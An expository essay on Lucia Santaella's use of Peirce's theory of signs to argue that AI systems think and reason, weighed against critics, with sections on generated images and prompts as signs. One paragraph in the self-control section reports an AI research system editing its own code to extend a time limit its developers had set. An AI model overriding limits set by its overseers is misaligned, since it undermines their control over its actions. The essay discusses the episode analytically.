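# Lucia Santaella on whether AI systems produce signs and meaning

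## Who is Lucia Santaella, and what does Peirce mean by a sign?

Lucia Santaella is a Brazilian scholar of semiotics, the study of signs and how they acquire meaning. She teaches at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP) and is best known for her work on Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American scientist and philosopher. In hundreds of publications, she has explained his theory of signs and applied it to literature, media and digital culture. In the 2020s she began applying it to artificial intelligence, and she uses it to argue that AI systems think and reason.

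Santaella coordinates the Centre for Peircean Studies at PUC-SP, where she also founded the graduate programme in Technologies of Intelligence and Digital Design, which opened in 2006. By 2020, its students were already writing theses on computers as semiotic agents and on the semiotics of artificial life (Colapietro and Nöth, 2020, *A dialogue on cognitive semiotics*). In an interview with Ormaneze (2024), *O que pode a inteligência artificial?* ("What can artificial intelligence do?"), Santaella says her own articles on AI and creativity date from 2021. She also says that specialising in a North American philosopher from south of the equator is "above all, very solitary", though gifted doctoral students kept her going. Brazilian and other Latin American colleagues preferred the French post-structuralists, while the analytic philosophers who dominate English-speaking departments had little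 interest in Peirce's wider questions.

Peirce, who earned his living as a physical scientist at the United States Coast Survey until 1891, never completed a definitive statement of his theory of signs. He kept redefining the sign in articles, lectures, letters and drafts, and Marty (1997) collected more than fifty versions written between 1865 and 1911. Their wording varies and some of them disagree, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, all the main versions share the same three-part structure.

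### Sign, object and interpretant

A sign is anything that stands for something, called its object, and can produce an interpretive effect, called its interpretant. Suppose a doctor takes a patient's temperature, the thermometer reads 39 °C, and the doctor thinks "fever". The reading is a sign, its object is the heat of the patient's body, and its interpretant is the doctor's thought.

In Peirce's vocabulary, the object "determines" the sign and the sign "determines" the interpretant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the object's role more as a constraint than as a cause. A molehill is a sign of a mole only if it shows that a mole was there, and the colour of the soil is irrelevant. Likewise, the body's heat constrains what a thermometer reading must be to stand for that heat. Santaella (2001) points out in *¿Por qué la semiótica de Peirce es también una teoría de la comunicación?*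 that a sign represents its object only in part and may represent it falsely. If a healthy patient has just drunk hot tea, the thermometer may read 39 °C. Peirce therefore distinguished the dynamical object (the body heat as it really is) from the immediate object (the body heat as the reading presents it).

In a text of about 1902 that Marty reproduces, Peirce insisted that no combination of two-term relations adds up to a sign. For example, the patient's heat can push the thermometer up to 39, and the sight of "39" can remind the doctor of a friend's thirty-ninth birthday. Heat has then acted on the thermometer, and the thermometer on the doctor, but nobody has learned anything about the patient. The reading works as a sign only if the doctor's thought is about the patient's heat because the reading is about it.

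The interpretant thus ends up standing for the same object as the sign did, and so it can serve as a sign itself. Peirce's name for this action of signs, in which a sign, its object and its interpretant join and the interpretant can become a new sign, is semiosis. With a pharmacist added, the example runs through three rounds of it:

| Sign | Object | Interpretant |
|---|---|---|
| The reading, 39 °C | The heat of the patient's body | The doctor's thought "fever" |
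| The thought "fever" | The same heat, now classed as a symptom | The doctor's act of prescribing a drug |
| The written prescription | The same heat, now as something to bring down | The pharmacist's handing over of the drug |

In a dictionary entry of 1902, Peirce wrote that the chain of interpretants must go on for ever, and that a sign whose series of interpretants stops is to that extent imperfect. Two years later he allowed that an interpretant need not be a sign, which would let the chain end with the drug. Commentators still disagree about how much of the endless series remains in his late work. Peirce did settle that the interpretant need not exist yet. A thermometer that nobody has looked at still carries a sign, because somebody could read it.

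### The interpretant is not the interpreter

The doctor is the interpreter, and the interpretant is what the reading brings about in the doctor. The two words are easy to mix up, and the English abstract of Santaella's 2001 article uses "interpreter" where the Spanish has *interpretante*.

Peirce's own wording is partly responsible for the idea that a sign needs a human interpreter. In a 1908 letter to the British philosopher Victoria Welby, he defined the interpretant as an effect "upon a person", but added that those words were "a sop to Cerberus" (a concession), because he despaired of making his broader conception understood. He had stated that conception plainly in a 1902 application to the Carnegie Institution, where he wrote that his definition of a sign refers to human thought no more than the definition of a line as the path of a particle does. Marty reproduces both texts.

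According to Santaella, Peirce reached his concept of the sign by starting with a conversation, in which a speaker sends a message to an interpreter, and removing whatever was peculiar to people talking. He replaced the message with the sign, the interpreter with the interpretant and, most puzzlingly, the speaker with the object, because reality is what ultimately speaks through any sign. Santaella holds that the resulting pattern fits exchanges between people and animals, people and machines, machines and machines, and even molecules. Oddly, the definition she chooses to show this generality is the one that mentions people, in the phrase "upon a person".

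Peirce's texts do not all support her reading. In the same dictionary entry of 1902, he writes that "intelligent consciousness must enter into the series" of interpretants, but in a manuscript from about that year he says that consciousness does not seem essential to understanding a sign. Anyone who holds that interpretation can occur outside human minds is choosing the manuscript over the dictionary entry. The letter to Welby, which is later and explicit, makes that choice reasonable.

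Interpretants can also be emotional (a feeling), energetic (an action or effort) or logical (a thought or habit). The reading of 39 °C may produce all three kinds: a twinge of worry, a reach for the prescription pad, and both the thought "fever" and the doctor's underlying habit of treating such readings as fevers. A piece of music may produce only a feeling. Peirce remarked that the logical interpretant belongs to the future. Habit illustrates this, since it concerns what the doctor would do with the next such reading as well as this one.

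The division follows a much older one by Peirce. In *What Is a Sign?* (1894), he imagines a man dreaming of the colour red, a state of pure feeling. A steam whistle startles the man, and he claps his hands to his ears. Then he notices that the whistle stops when he opens the door and starts again when he shuts it. He is thinking only at this stage, because he is learning that a rule governs what happens.

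A second set of names sorts interpretants by how far interpretation has got. The immediate interpretant is what a sign is fit to convey, the dynamical interpretant is the effect it actually has, and the final interpretant is the effect it would have if interpretation ran its full course. According to Schmidt (2022), in *Peirce's evolving interpretants*, scholars have long debated how this set and the first fit together. Santaella combines and subdivides the two sets into nine levels.

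### Icon, index and symbol

Peirce recognised three ways a sign can be tied to its object. An icon stands for its object by resembling it, as a drawing of a dog does. An index stands for its object through a real connection with it, as a weathercock does when the wind turns it. A symbol stands for its object by a rule or habit, and most words are symbols.

One sign can be an icon, an index and a symbol at once. Peirce's own example of a mixed case is the photograph, which resembles its subject and is also physically tied to it, since the camera forced the image to correspond to nature point by point. A thermometer can be all three. It is an index of temperature because heat drives the reading, and Philosign's online tutorial *The Three Correlates* uses it as an example. In a mercury thermometer, the column is also an icon. It lengthens as the patient gets hotter, so its heights keep the order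 of the temperatures. The reading is a symbol too, because the numeral and the Celsius scale work only for people who have learned them. The line between normal and feverish is also a convention. Gaenger (2025) describes 37 °C and 38 °C as standards that physicians came to accept in the nineteenth century.

Only an index can point to a particular existing thing. A picture of a wheel does not show whether any such wheel exists, and Peirce thought the same was true of words other than proper names. He imagined two men meeting on a country road. One says that the owner of "that house" is the richest man in those parts. The other has to ask which house, and learns something only when he makes out a particular house on a hill, some seven kilometres away. If he then tells people in a distant village that the owner of a house is the richest man in those parts, his remark refers to nothing until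 he explains how to find the house. Similarly, a slip of paper with "39 °C" on it, lying in a hospital corridor, is no use to anyone because nothing connects it to a particular patient.

Peirce thought all reasoning mixes icons, indices and symbols. He compared indices to the hard parts of the body, which hold thought "stiffly up to the realities", and icons to its blood. He also thought symbols grow in meaning, as words such as "force" and "wealth" mean more to us than they did to our ancestors. "Fever" is also a fair example, since its meaning grew when physicians tied it to a number.

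### Quasi-minds and continuity

Even if an interpretant need not occur in a person, it must occur in something. Peirce calls this a quasi-mind, meaning anything, human or not, in which signs can have their effect. The doctor is one, but it is harder to say what else counts. Colapietro and Nöth discuss a 1906 passage in which Peirce says that thought does not require a brain and appears in the work of bees and in crystals. In another passage, from 1902, he holds that a living writer's thoughts are more truly in the printed copies of the book than in the writer's brain. Romanini, in *Semiose, Inteligência e Inferência Ativa* (2025), reads the term broadly, so that some elementary form of mind exists wherever there is learning, growth or adaptation.

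Peirce could be stricter than that. Around 1902 he wrote that a sunflower turning towards the sun would represent the sun if the very act of turning made it able to reproduce another sunflower that turned in the same way, with the same power to reproduce. But he added that thought was "the chief, if not the only, mode of representation". Vincent Colapietro, an American Peirce scholar, thinks Peirce used "quasi" as a hedge because he did not want to claim too much for such things, but did not want a sharp divide either.

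He refused the divide because of synechism, the doctrine that mind and matter are continuous and differ by degree. Colapietro uses it to explain how thoughts come to be about anything. A hungry animal follows a smell because it takes the smell to indicate food, and it may be wrong. Its search is already about something before any reflection takes place, and Colapietro suggests that more abstract kinds of aboutness evolved from purposeful behaviour like this.

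A doctrine of degrees invites the complaint that it puts minds everywhere, a view philosophers call panpsychism. Santaella, in *La relevancia de C. S. Peirce hoy* (2025), answers with Peirce's account of habit. He regarded the laws of nature as habits that the universe has taken on and that go on evolving. They change very slowly in physical nature and faster in living things. Human beings change their habits fastest of all, and Santaella connects this with error: no other species makes so many mistakes, or learns so quickly from them. I'd be wrong to call a crystal and a doctor equals on this account, 

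but the crystal keeps a place at the bottom of the scale, so the answer narrows the complaint without quite removing it.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

Thought moves from sign to sign, and some of those moves are inferences. In a deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. For example, if any temperature of 38 °C or more counts as a fever and a patient's temperature is 39 °C, then the patient has a fever. In an induction, we generalize from a sample to a whole or test a hypothesis against cases. If a drug has lowered the temperature of 45 out of 50 patients, the doctor infers that it works in roughly nine out of ten patients.

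Abduction forms a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact. For example, a patient who was well yesterday has a temperature of 39 °C today. A bacterial throat infection would explain this, so perhaps the patient has one. The guess may be wrong, because influenza or hot tea drunk just before the measurement would explain the reading just as well.

Romanini describes how the three form a cycle in an inquiry. Abduction is proposing a hypothesis. Deduction is working out what to expect if the hypothesis is true, for example that a throat swab should show the bacteria. Induction is comparing that expectation with what the laboratory finds, and if the two don't match, the doctor makes another guess. Peirce's man with the steam whistle goes through much the same steps when he suspects the door and opens it again to check.

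Santaella ranks abduction highest of the three. In the interview with Ormaneze, she describes it as instinctive reasoning, a human potential behind every scientific discovery, and the point where science and art meet. Her 2025 essay traces it to an instinct that Peirce attributed to all living things, including plants, and that becomes creative in humans.

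## Does a machine interpret signs, or only process them?

Santaella (2024) argues in *Novos dilemas da IA* ("New dilemmas of AI") that AI "in any of its forms" thinks and reasons, while many critics think no machine can reason at all. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and its developers said that it reasons the way people do. Santaella agrees with them and goes further by including all AI.

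### From signs in action to neural networks

Santaella starts by defining thinking as signs in action, since thought exists only in signs. She draws on the view in twentieth-century linguistics that there is no thought without language, and on semiotics, which extended "language" to every kind of sign. Reasoning is narrower than thinking, because it requires self-control. A mind that drifts from one memory to the next is thinking, but it reasons only when it controls the direction of its thoughts.

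Santaella next separates logic from psychology. Human thinking is an inner dialogue in which a present self addresses a future self, and it is full of feelings, wishes and fears. Logic describes reasoning without them. She calls what remains a skeleton, and says it is much the same in all minds. Nothing in the skeleton is unique to humans, so a machine might have it too.

According to Amini (2008), in *Logical machines*, Peirce made a related point by using machines to argue against psychologism, the view that logic rests on facts about human psychology. If a device with a crank can get from true premises to a true conclusion, the conclusion's validity can hardly depend on how someone's mind works. But this argument is only about validity. A description of reasoning that leaves out feeling does not prove that something without feelings can reason, so Santaella still has to show that machines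 carry out the inferences.

Santaella leaves abduction to humans for now and starts with induction. Peirce distinguished three forms of it. Crude induction assumes that the future will not wholly contradict past experience. Quantitative induction estimates a proportion in a whole class from the proportion in a sample. Qualitative induction weighs pieces of evidence that can't be counted as equal units. Santaella assigns AI to the quantitative form, which she considers the strongest. For example, a neural network trained on the records of ten thousand feverish patients generalizes from that sample when it estimates the chance that the next patient has a bacterial infection. She adds that the data come from reality and that the results must be checked against it, because she sees reality as the first to say "no" to our mistakes.

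Santaella also argues that neural networks use deduction, because they run on statistics, which mixes deduction with induction. Peirce recognised deductions about probabilities as well as strict ones. Neural networks classify, select, correlate and model, and their training adjusts numerical weights in long series of equations. She asks what could count as reasoning if this doesn't.

This inference is too quick, because equations also describe a falling stone, which deduces nothing. A network does compute its output by rules, which is closer to deduction, but so does a pocket calculator. Peirce would have accepted that the calculator reasons. Nöth (2008), in *Sign machines in the framework of Semiotics Unbounded*, quotes his 1902 remark that "numerical computation is reasoning". Santaella can therefore cite Peirce in support of this step, but accepting it makes reasoning very common.

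### Intelligence as learning

The essay builds on Santaella's earlier book *A inteligência artificial é inteligente?* ("Is artificial intelligence intelligent?", 2023), which has a chapter on why the action of signs is intelligent action and how it differs in degree. Santaella restates the book's main claim in an article from the same year, *A expansão artificial da inteligência humana* ("The artificial expansion of human intelligence"), and the steps that follow come from that article.

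Santaella argues that learning is central to the abilities that make up intelligence. AI algorithms learn, organise themselves, correct their errors and reach their targets, so she considers it a mistake to deny them intelligence. Her main example is backpropagation, the procedure that trains most neural networks. It compares the network's output with the output the trainers want, then changes the connections layer by layer to bring the two closer. She also borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's definition that an entity is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives.

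None of this requires consciousness, which Santaella treats as a separate matter. Consciousness is interior and hard to share, whereas human intelligence is partly outside us, in languages and codes that many people use. She thinks machine intelligence differs from ours because machines have no hormones, fatigue or sleep. But she finds it curious that people who readily attribute intelligence to animals and plants resist attributing it to machines.

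Santaella could have made more of what the claim about learning implies for signs. A habit can be an interpretant, and a trained network has something like a habit, because earlier cases change how it responds to the next one. The difficulty is that someone other than the network decided which responses were right.

### What continuity proves

A reader who believes that only living things can have minds will object to Santaella's first definition. Her answer is synechism. In *Peirce's more-than-human philosophy, its precursors, and its heirs*, Winfried Nöth, a German semiotician at PUC-SP, and his colleague Santaella (2022) contrast it with Descartes's view that human minds are the only thinking things. Most of their evidence concerns animals. In 1901, for example, Peirce rejected his old teachers' view that dogs merely associate ideas, and wrote that dogs "do, occasionally, really reason".

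Nöth and Santaella write that, for Peirce, plants, machines and the whole universe are "candidates" for having minds, because the universe is evolving and evolution presupposes creativity. This is weak support for the idea that machines can think, since the same reasoning would make gravel a candidate. Continuity does rule out the objection that a machine cannot think simply because it is a machine, but how far along the scale a given machine is depends on the machine.

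In 1902, Peirce imagined a psychologist cutting out a lobe of his brain, finding that Peirce could no longer express himself, and concluding that his faculty of language was in that lobe. Peirce answered that if the psychologist had stolen his inkstand, he couldn't have gone on with his discussion either, and "the very thoughts would not come", so the faculty was in the inkstand too. On this view, thinking already relies on tools. Nöth, who quotes the passage, adds that ink and neurons are both means by which a thought takes effect, but neither supplies its purpose.

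### Whose self-control?

Santaella defines reasoning by self-control but leaves self-control out of her argument about neural networks. She shows that they infer, but not that they monitor their inferences. To reassure sceptics, she points out that humans choose and build the architectures, train the algorithms and set the target. By her own definition, the control seems to belong to the engineers, so the network would be thinking but not reasoning.

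She could reply that self-control has degrees, as a believer in synechism would expect. The human case gives this some support. Doctors do not choose the brains they were born with, their medical school's syllabus or their hospital's aim of curing people, yet they still reason. So people setting a network's target cannot disqualify it. It matters more whether the system, once it has a target, can detect that it is going wrong and correct itself.

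Backpropagation looks like only a faint case of this. The network corrects its errors, as a thermostat does, but it does not determine what counts as an error, and engineers wrote the correction procedure.

Models that check their own steps are a better case of machine interpretation. A model like o1 can write out a step, find a mistake in it and try another. The first step is a sign, and the correction is its interpretant. This comes close to the inner dialogue in Santaella's account of human thought. Peirce described the same dialogue in 1905, writing that a person who reasons is trying to persuade a "critical self" that is just coming into life. Nöth wrote in 2008 that machines have no such self, but a model that rejects its own draft has something that does part of that self's job. Oddly, Santaella opens her essay with o1 but never uses it this way. Her proof rests on neural networks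 in general, including the many that give their answer in a single pass.

The essay's second case is the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that devises experiments, runs them and writes them up. During tests it tried to edit its own code to extend the time limit its developers had set, when it could have made the code run faster. Santaella is reminded of the desire of living things to endure, and of the androids in *Blade Runner* who attack their maker because he gave them short lives. I see no need for the androids, 

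a sceptic might answer, because the time limit stood between the system and a finished experiment, and moving it was one way to finish. The system chose among means to an end that people had given it. Nothing in the episode points to a wish to go on existing.

Santaella's definition therefore fits models that revise their own steps, to a degree. It does not fit AI in any of its forms.

### Peirce's logical machines

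Peirce took up the question in 1887 in *Logical Machines*, which examines two devices, one by the English logician W. S. Jevons and one by Peirce's former student Allan Marquand. The user of Jevons's machine types premises on a keyboard. Given "All D is C" and "All C is B", the machine displays the eight combinations of A, B, C, D and their negatives that the premises allow. Every combination that includes D also includes B, so all D is B. But the user has to notice this, and Peirce thought that was harder than drawing the conclusion without the machine.

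Peirce wrote that a reasoning machine works because its builder gives its parts the same relation that holds among the things reasoned about. For example, if event A in the machine always causes B, and B always causes C, then A causes C, and the machine has gone from "if A then B" and "if B then C" to "if A then C". In this sense every machine reasons, and so does a chemist's still. This supports Santaella less than it seems to, because reasoning in this sense does little to distinguish AI from a still.

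Peirce also found two "inherent impotencies" in every machine. The first is that it lacks initiative, so it cannot find its own problems or choose between possible procedures. He gave the example of a theorem about ten lines in a plane, whose proof takes 70 or 80 very simple steps, and asked how a machine could ever find its way through them. Peirce didn't count this lack of initiative as a defect in a machine, since "we do not want it to do its own business, but ours". The second is that its capacity is fixed. Jevons's machine could handle four letters, while a mind with a pencil and plenty of paper has no such limit.

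Much of this criticism is out of date. Programs now find far longer proofs and choose between possible steps, and one language model can take on tasks that its makers never listed. The criticism that machines don't find their own problems still has some force. Sakana says the AI Scientist generates its own research ideas, but it does so because people built it to.

### Genuine semiosis and quasi-semiosis

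Some twenty years later, Peirce made a distinction that is more awkward for Santaella. In a passage that Nöth quotes, he says that a Jacquard loom, which weaves patterns from punched cards, works only as a "quasi-sign", because it is incapable of "the triadic production of the interpretant". He then imagines a thermometer wired to a heating and cooling apparatus. He writes that we call this "automatic regulation" and oppose it in our minds to the action of a sign. Heat moves the thermometer and the thermometer switches the heater, but nothing takes the reading to be about the heat.

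Together with the 1887 paper, this implies that machines can reason without semiosis. For Santaella that should be impossible, since she defines reasoning as a kind of sign action. If Peirce was right both times, a machine's inference doesn't prove that the machine is using signs. Santaella might reply that Peirce was reporting what people say "in ordinary parlance", and that he knew only machines whose input completely determined their output.

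Nöth develops the second reply. His test for semiosis is final causation, in which a process tends towards an end that it could reach by various means. Deterministic machines work only by efficient causation, in which one event simply brings about another. Their purposes belong to their users, so they produce only quasi-semiosis. But autonomy is a matter of degree, and he saw "rudiments of semiosis" in machines that learn, correct themselves or find their way by trial and error. He counts Santaella among the scholars who see a gradual passage from matter to mind, unlike the American philosopher T. L. Short, who finds no semiosis outside living things.

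Purpose is the better of Nöth's two criteria, because a loom that picked its cards at random would no longer be deterministic but would interpret no more than before.

Sixteen years later, Nöth (2024) goes further in *Cognição, compreensão e algoritmos* ("Cognition, comprehension and algorithms"), claiming that algorithms make computers interpret and produce signs, and are themselves "semiotic agents". He compares a doorkeeper who recognises the residents of a building with a camera that recognises them and opens the door. An algorithm, he argues, is a general rule in symbols, and its steps lead to a result as premises lead to a conclusion. This shows that an algorithm is a sign, but leaves open whether the machine that runs it is an interpreter. One of Nöth's own examples of an algorithm is a recipe for rice, and in that case the interpreter is the cook.

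### Three critics

Olezza, in *Inteligencia artificial, semiosis y sistemas complejos* ("Artificial intelligence, semiosis and complex systems"), thinks that machines lack spontaneity. Peirce found semiosis in microbes, bees and the cells of a decapitated frog, all of them complex systems, but denied that logical machines have it. Olezza identifies the initiative he found lacking in machines with self-organisation, meaning order that arises without a controller inside or outside the system, as in a flock of birds. Like such systems, artificial neural networks have no central processor, tolerate damage and learn. But she concludes that they do not organise themselves and so have no semiosis.

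Santaella writes the opposite, that algorithms do organise themselves, though neither author argues the point at length. Olezza gives Santaella's view some support when she writes that a network can generate its own distribution of weights as it learns. But self-organisation is different from initiative, since a flock of birds organises itself without setting itself any problems.

In *El impacto de la inteligencia artificial en la semiosis humana* ("The impact of artificial intelligence on human semiosis"), Lucifora argues that machines have their own "machinic" semiosis but do not think. Her main example is IMPACT, a system that scored public school teachers in Washington, D.C. Half of a teacher's evaluation depended on how pupils' test results had changed from one year to the next, and 206 teachers lost their jobs at the end of the 2009–10 school year. In Lucifora's analysis, the test results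 are the signs and the pupils' learning is the object. The teacher's score is a logical interpretant and the recommendation to dismiss is an energetic one, but there are no emotional interpretants.

The example also shows how such a chain goes wrong. A highly regarded teacher was dismissed because her pupils' results had fallen, but it later emerged that their previous teacher had raised the earlier results by altering their answers. The system had access to the pupils' learning only as the tests represented it.

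Lucifora thinks that what machines can really do matters less than how people treat them. If a school district treats the scores as complete interpretations, the effects are the same as if they were. That is true of the effects on the teachers, but it doesn't settle whether the machine interprets signs. A critic could say that the scores became signs only when officials read them. Lucifora's position is also hard to reconcile with Santaella's definitions, since Lucifora says that machines cannot reason but also that they can perform deduction and often induction.

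Barbosa (2026), in *Hermenêutica dos signos e algoritmos* ("Hermeneutics of signs and algorithms"), denies that machines interpret signs. Language models calculate which word is likely to follow another, and Barbosa considers it marketing to call this interpretation. In Barbosa's view, a sign stands for something to somebody who has a body, a history and a life in the world. Barbosa, who teaches law, fears that people will hand their own responsibility to algorithms, for instance when a program trained on past judgments repeats their injustices and is presented as impartial.

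The fear is reasonable, but the argument relies on the wording that Peirce called a sop to Cerberus. Barbosa also cites Santaella in support, quoting an earlier book in which she says that there is no sign without an interpretant to give it life. He takes this to require a living interpreter, though the quotation mentions only an interpretant. He even accepts that a model may generate "chains of artificial interpretants", and objects only that they are not grounded in lived experience. He also argues that we can't credit a system with interpretation when its own makers can't explain how it reaches its answers. That would count against people too, because, as Nöth remarks, we don't know exactly what goes on in the doorkeeper's brain.

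### A program in the doctor's place

Suppose the thermometer now sends its reading of 39 °C to a program. The program's only rule is that 38 °C or more is a fever, so it displays "fever" and recommends a drug. The positions apply to this case as follows.

| Author | What the word "fever" on the screen would be |
|---|---|
| Peirce | The conclusion of a reasoning machine, but a product of automatic regulation |
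| Santaella | The conclusion of a deduction, and so a thought |
| Nöth, in 2008 | Quasi-semiosis, serving the hospital's purpose |
| Nöth, in 2024 | A sign that the program produced by interpreting another sign |
| Olezza | An imitation of semiosis by a system with no spontaneity |
| Lucifora | A logical interpretant, with the recommended drug as an energetic one and no twinge of worry |
| Barbosa | The result of a calculation, which means something only once a person reads it |

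Peirce's view and Nöth's 2008 view are more convincing here, because the program would do the same if the number came from a kettle, and nothing in it treats 39 as being about a patient.

A language model in its place could also receive the nurse's notes. It might write "fever", read that the patient has just drunk hot tea, withdraw the word and ask for a second measurement in half an hour. Unlike a thermostat, it would be treating the reading as something that can misrepresent the patient's temperature, and looking for another sign of the same object to check it. Santaella's description fits this case well, including the self-control, and Nöth's "rudiments" would understate it. Olezza would still ask whether anything in the model organised itself. Barbosa would not be persuaded, because he thinks the model lacks a life and that checking cannot give it one.

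## What kinds of signs do machines make, and what is left to humans?

Generative AI systems produce pictures and text that people read as signs, whether or not the systems interpreted anything in making them. A photograph of a dog and a picture that a program has made from the words "a brown dog on a beach" are both icons, because both look like a dog. The photograph is also an index of one particular dog, since light from that dog reached the camera. The program's picture has no such connection to a particular dog, so it can't be an index of one, but it may be an index of something else.

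### What a generated picture points to

The answer depends on how the picture is made. Santaella (2023), in *IA generativa de imágenes y los problemas de la creatividad* ("Image-generating AI and the problems of creativity"), describes diffusion, a common technique. Developers take existing pictures and change a few pixels at a time until only random dots are left. They then train a neural network to reverse the process. The trained network starts with random dots and makes them a little less random on each of many passes, until they form a picture. The network has also learned from a vast number of pictures paired with text, so the words "brown dog" can steer the result.

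The film scholar Telles, in *Do índice ao modelo* ("From index to model"), concludes that generated images have lost every indexical tie to the material world. The program computes every pixel afresh, so a face in the result is close to an average of many faces and is not any particular person's. Many people imagine these images as collages, but each piece of a collage would keep its tie to whatever the camera had recorded. Telles borrows the writer Salvaggio's description of a generated image as an infographic about the dataset behind it.

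That phrase counts against Telles's conclusion. We can learn about a dataset from an infographic only if the data shaped it, and a real connection of this kind makes a sign an index. The average temperature on a hospital ward depends on the heat of every patient there but doesn't single out any of them. Similarly, the generated dog is an index of the training pictures taken together, of the model and of the prompt. Most of those pictures may well be photographs of real dogs, so the image would still be connected to the material world, though too diffusely to lead anyone to a particular animal.

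Telles's own example clearly shows the tie to the user's instructions. It is a set of four black-and-white street scenes made with QR ControlNet, a tool for embedding one image in another. In one, children in face masks stand under billboards covered in meaningless lettering. When the picture is small, their hair and bodies spell OBEY. Up close, the picture is an icon of a street. The word is a symbol, and its presence is an index of what the user fed into the program.

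The practical danger is that viewers take an icon for an index. Santaella and Kaufman (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence as humans’ fourth narcissistic wound*, use Peirce's theory of perception to explain the power of the fake pictures of the Pope in a puffer coat. We judge what we see as we see it, and we can doubt that judgement only later, if something makes us suspicious. Someone who sees the picture therefore accepts at first that the Pope wore the coat.

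In her article on image generators, Santaella concentrates on translation and says little about indices. She calls this translation "intersemiotic", meaning that it goes from one kind of sign to another, here from words to pictures. She rejects the charge that the resulting images are copies, but accepts that they often look stereotyped. She blames a flattening towards the average, which artists can resist if they know unusual styles and persist. She insists that the machine obeys the artist's desire to create and that only the artist has autonomy.

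### Four paradigms of the image, or five

Santaella classifies pictures by how people make them. She had identified three "paradigms" by 1998 and added a fourth in 2013, according to *IA Generativa* (Sabino, 2025), a master's dissertation she supervised at PUC-SP. Each paradigm begins with a technology that permanently changed picture-making. Sabino argues that generative AI begins a fifth.

| Paradigm | How a picture of a dog might come about |
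|---|---|
| Pre-photographic | A painter looks at a dog, or remembers one, and paints it by hand |
| Photographic | A camera records the light from a dog |
| Post-photographic | A designer builds a dog inside a computer and needs no real one |
| Hybrid | A designer places a photographed dog in a computer-built landscape |
| Sabino's fifth | Someone types "a brown dog on a beach" and a model makes the picture |

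Santaella compares paradigms by five criteria: how people produce the image, what the producer does, how the image is stored, how it travels and what the viewer does. In the dissertation, Sabino hypothesizes that generated images differ from all earlier ones on all five criteria, and concludes that humans and machines now create together.

The case for a fifth paradigm is strong on the first two criteria. Santaella writes that generated images don't start from a sketch, a camera or a computer model of the scene, which sets them apart from the first three paradigms. The case is much weaker on storage and transmission, since a generated image of a dog and a phone photo of one are both files that travel over the same networks. The hybrid paradigm is also broad enough to include much AI imagery. Santaella cites the media theorists Emanuele Arielli and Lev Manovich, who see generative systems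 as continuing the collage and montage of the 1910s and 1920s on a far larger scale. Whether there are four paradigms or five depends on how many criteria have to change, and a new way of producing images was enough to separate photography from painting.

### Faces and recipes

Machines read pictures as well as make them. Nöth compares a doorkeeper with a face-recognition camera that opens the door, and holds that the two read different kinds of icon. Peirce distinguished images, which share simple qualities such as colour with their objects, from diagrams, which share only relations among parts. The doorkeeper sees an image of the resident. The camera's software reduces the face to a network of points joined by lines, and compares the distances between them with those on file. The camera therefore reads a diagram, which is also an index because it belongs to one particular resident. The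 decision that follows is either to open the door or not to open it.

This analysis by Nöth is more exact than anything Santaella says about how a machine handles a picture. It also suggests that one file can belong to two classes. A generated picture of a dog is an image for the person who enjoys its brown fur, while a program that sorts pictures by shape may use it only as a diagram.

Nöth views an algorithm as a rule in symbols whose steps work like an argument. In Peirce's terms, this makes it an "argumentative symbolic legisign". A legisign is a sign that is a general type, like the word "dog" as opposed to one printing of it. An algorithm is a legisign because it is a rule for recurring tasks, so the timetable of a single meeting is not an algorithm. It is symbolic because someone has to learn the language it is written in.

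This fits the algorithms that people write, but it fits a trained network less well because its behaviour depends mostly on numerical weights that nobody wrote in any language and nobody can read as a series of steps. Peirce's word "habit" seems to describe these weights better.

After this classification, Nöth argues that we apply a double standard to humans and machines. When a cook follows someone else's recipe, we say that the cook acts, but when a machine in a cake factory follows the same recipe, we credit the engineer. He contends that if both follow rules that others devised, either both are semiotic agents or neither is.

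A passage by Peirce that Nöth quotes suggests an answer. Peirce describes a cook who wants an apple pie, though no pie in particular. She takes the nearest good apples and intends to use them even if she notices others, unless she has some reason to change her mind. The recipe serves something she wants, and she can depart from it. A factory machine with a fixed program has no such desire and can't depart from its program. But the engineer's authorship is a poor reason for withholding credit from a system that can vary its means, such as a language model that revises its own steps.

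### The prompt as a sign

A prompt is the text or other input a user gives to a generative model. In *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning*, Thellefsen, Dewi and Sørensen (2025) treat the prompt as a sign and the model's output as its interpretant. The output then becomes a new sign for the user, who interprets it and may write another prompt. They accept that the model matches statistical patterns without conscious understanding, but think it still takes part in this process.

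Their examples show how a prompt can work in each of Peirce's three ways:

- An icon shows the model what the answer should look like. A user who wants academic French supplies one English sentence with its translation, and the model continues in the same register.
- An index points to something in the conversation, as "the text above" does in a request for a summary.
- A symbol relies on convention. "What is the capital of Denmark?" works only because the model's training has captured what the words mean by custom.

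The index is the most telling of these. If a user asks a model to summarize "the text above" and then replaces that text, the same request yields a different summary, so the output depends on the specific object the prompt points to. This doesn't settle the dispute over genuine semiosis, because the cloth from a Jacquard loom also changes with its punched cards. But unlike a language model, which handles such pointers all the time, the loom has no sign that means "the card before this one".

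Thellefsen and colleagues identify the prompt's immediate object, the object as the sign presents it, with the user's intention. This part of the scheme is doubtful, because the question about Denmark presents Denmark as its object. We infer the user's wish to know from the fact that somebody typed the question, so the prompt is better described as a symbol of its topic and an index of the user's intention.

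Santaella and Kaufman also stress that user and model bring unequal backgrounds to the exchange. For a haiku about autumn, the user draws on autumns lived through and the model on associations in its training data. The user also learns what a given model tends to do and words the next prompt accordingly. This can take a lot of work. They report that Jason Allen, who won a Colorado competition with a picture made in the image generator Midjourney, spent more than 80 hours on over 900 versions. Allen decided which of the generated versions were good enough.

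### An extension of human intelligence

Santaella takes this partnership to be the normal case. In her 2023 article on the artificial expansion of intelligence, she agrees with the computer scientist Yann LeCun that AI will amplify human intelligence, as earlier machines amplified physical force, and will not replace it. She holds this view because the two have opposite strengths. AI can handle more data than people can, while people can imagine, anticipate and judge changing situations.

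She also explains why the extension feels alien. Speech and gesture are techniques too, but nobody notices this because they stay in the body. Discomfort begins when an ability moves outside the body, as memory did with writing and sight with the camera. Nöth takes the history further back, to the abacus as an extension of the fingers. He adds that writing already carried a risk people now associate with AI, because writers lost control of what a message meant once readers could interpret it without them.

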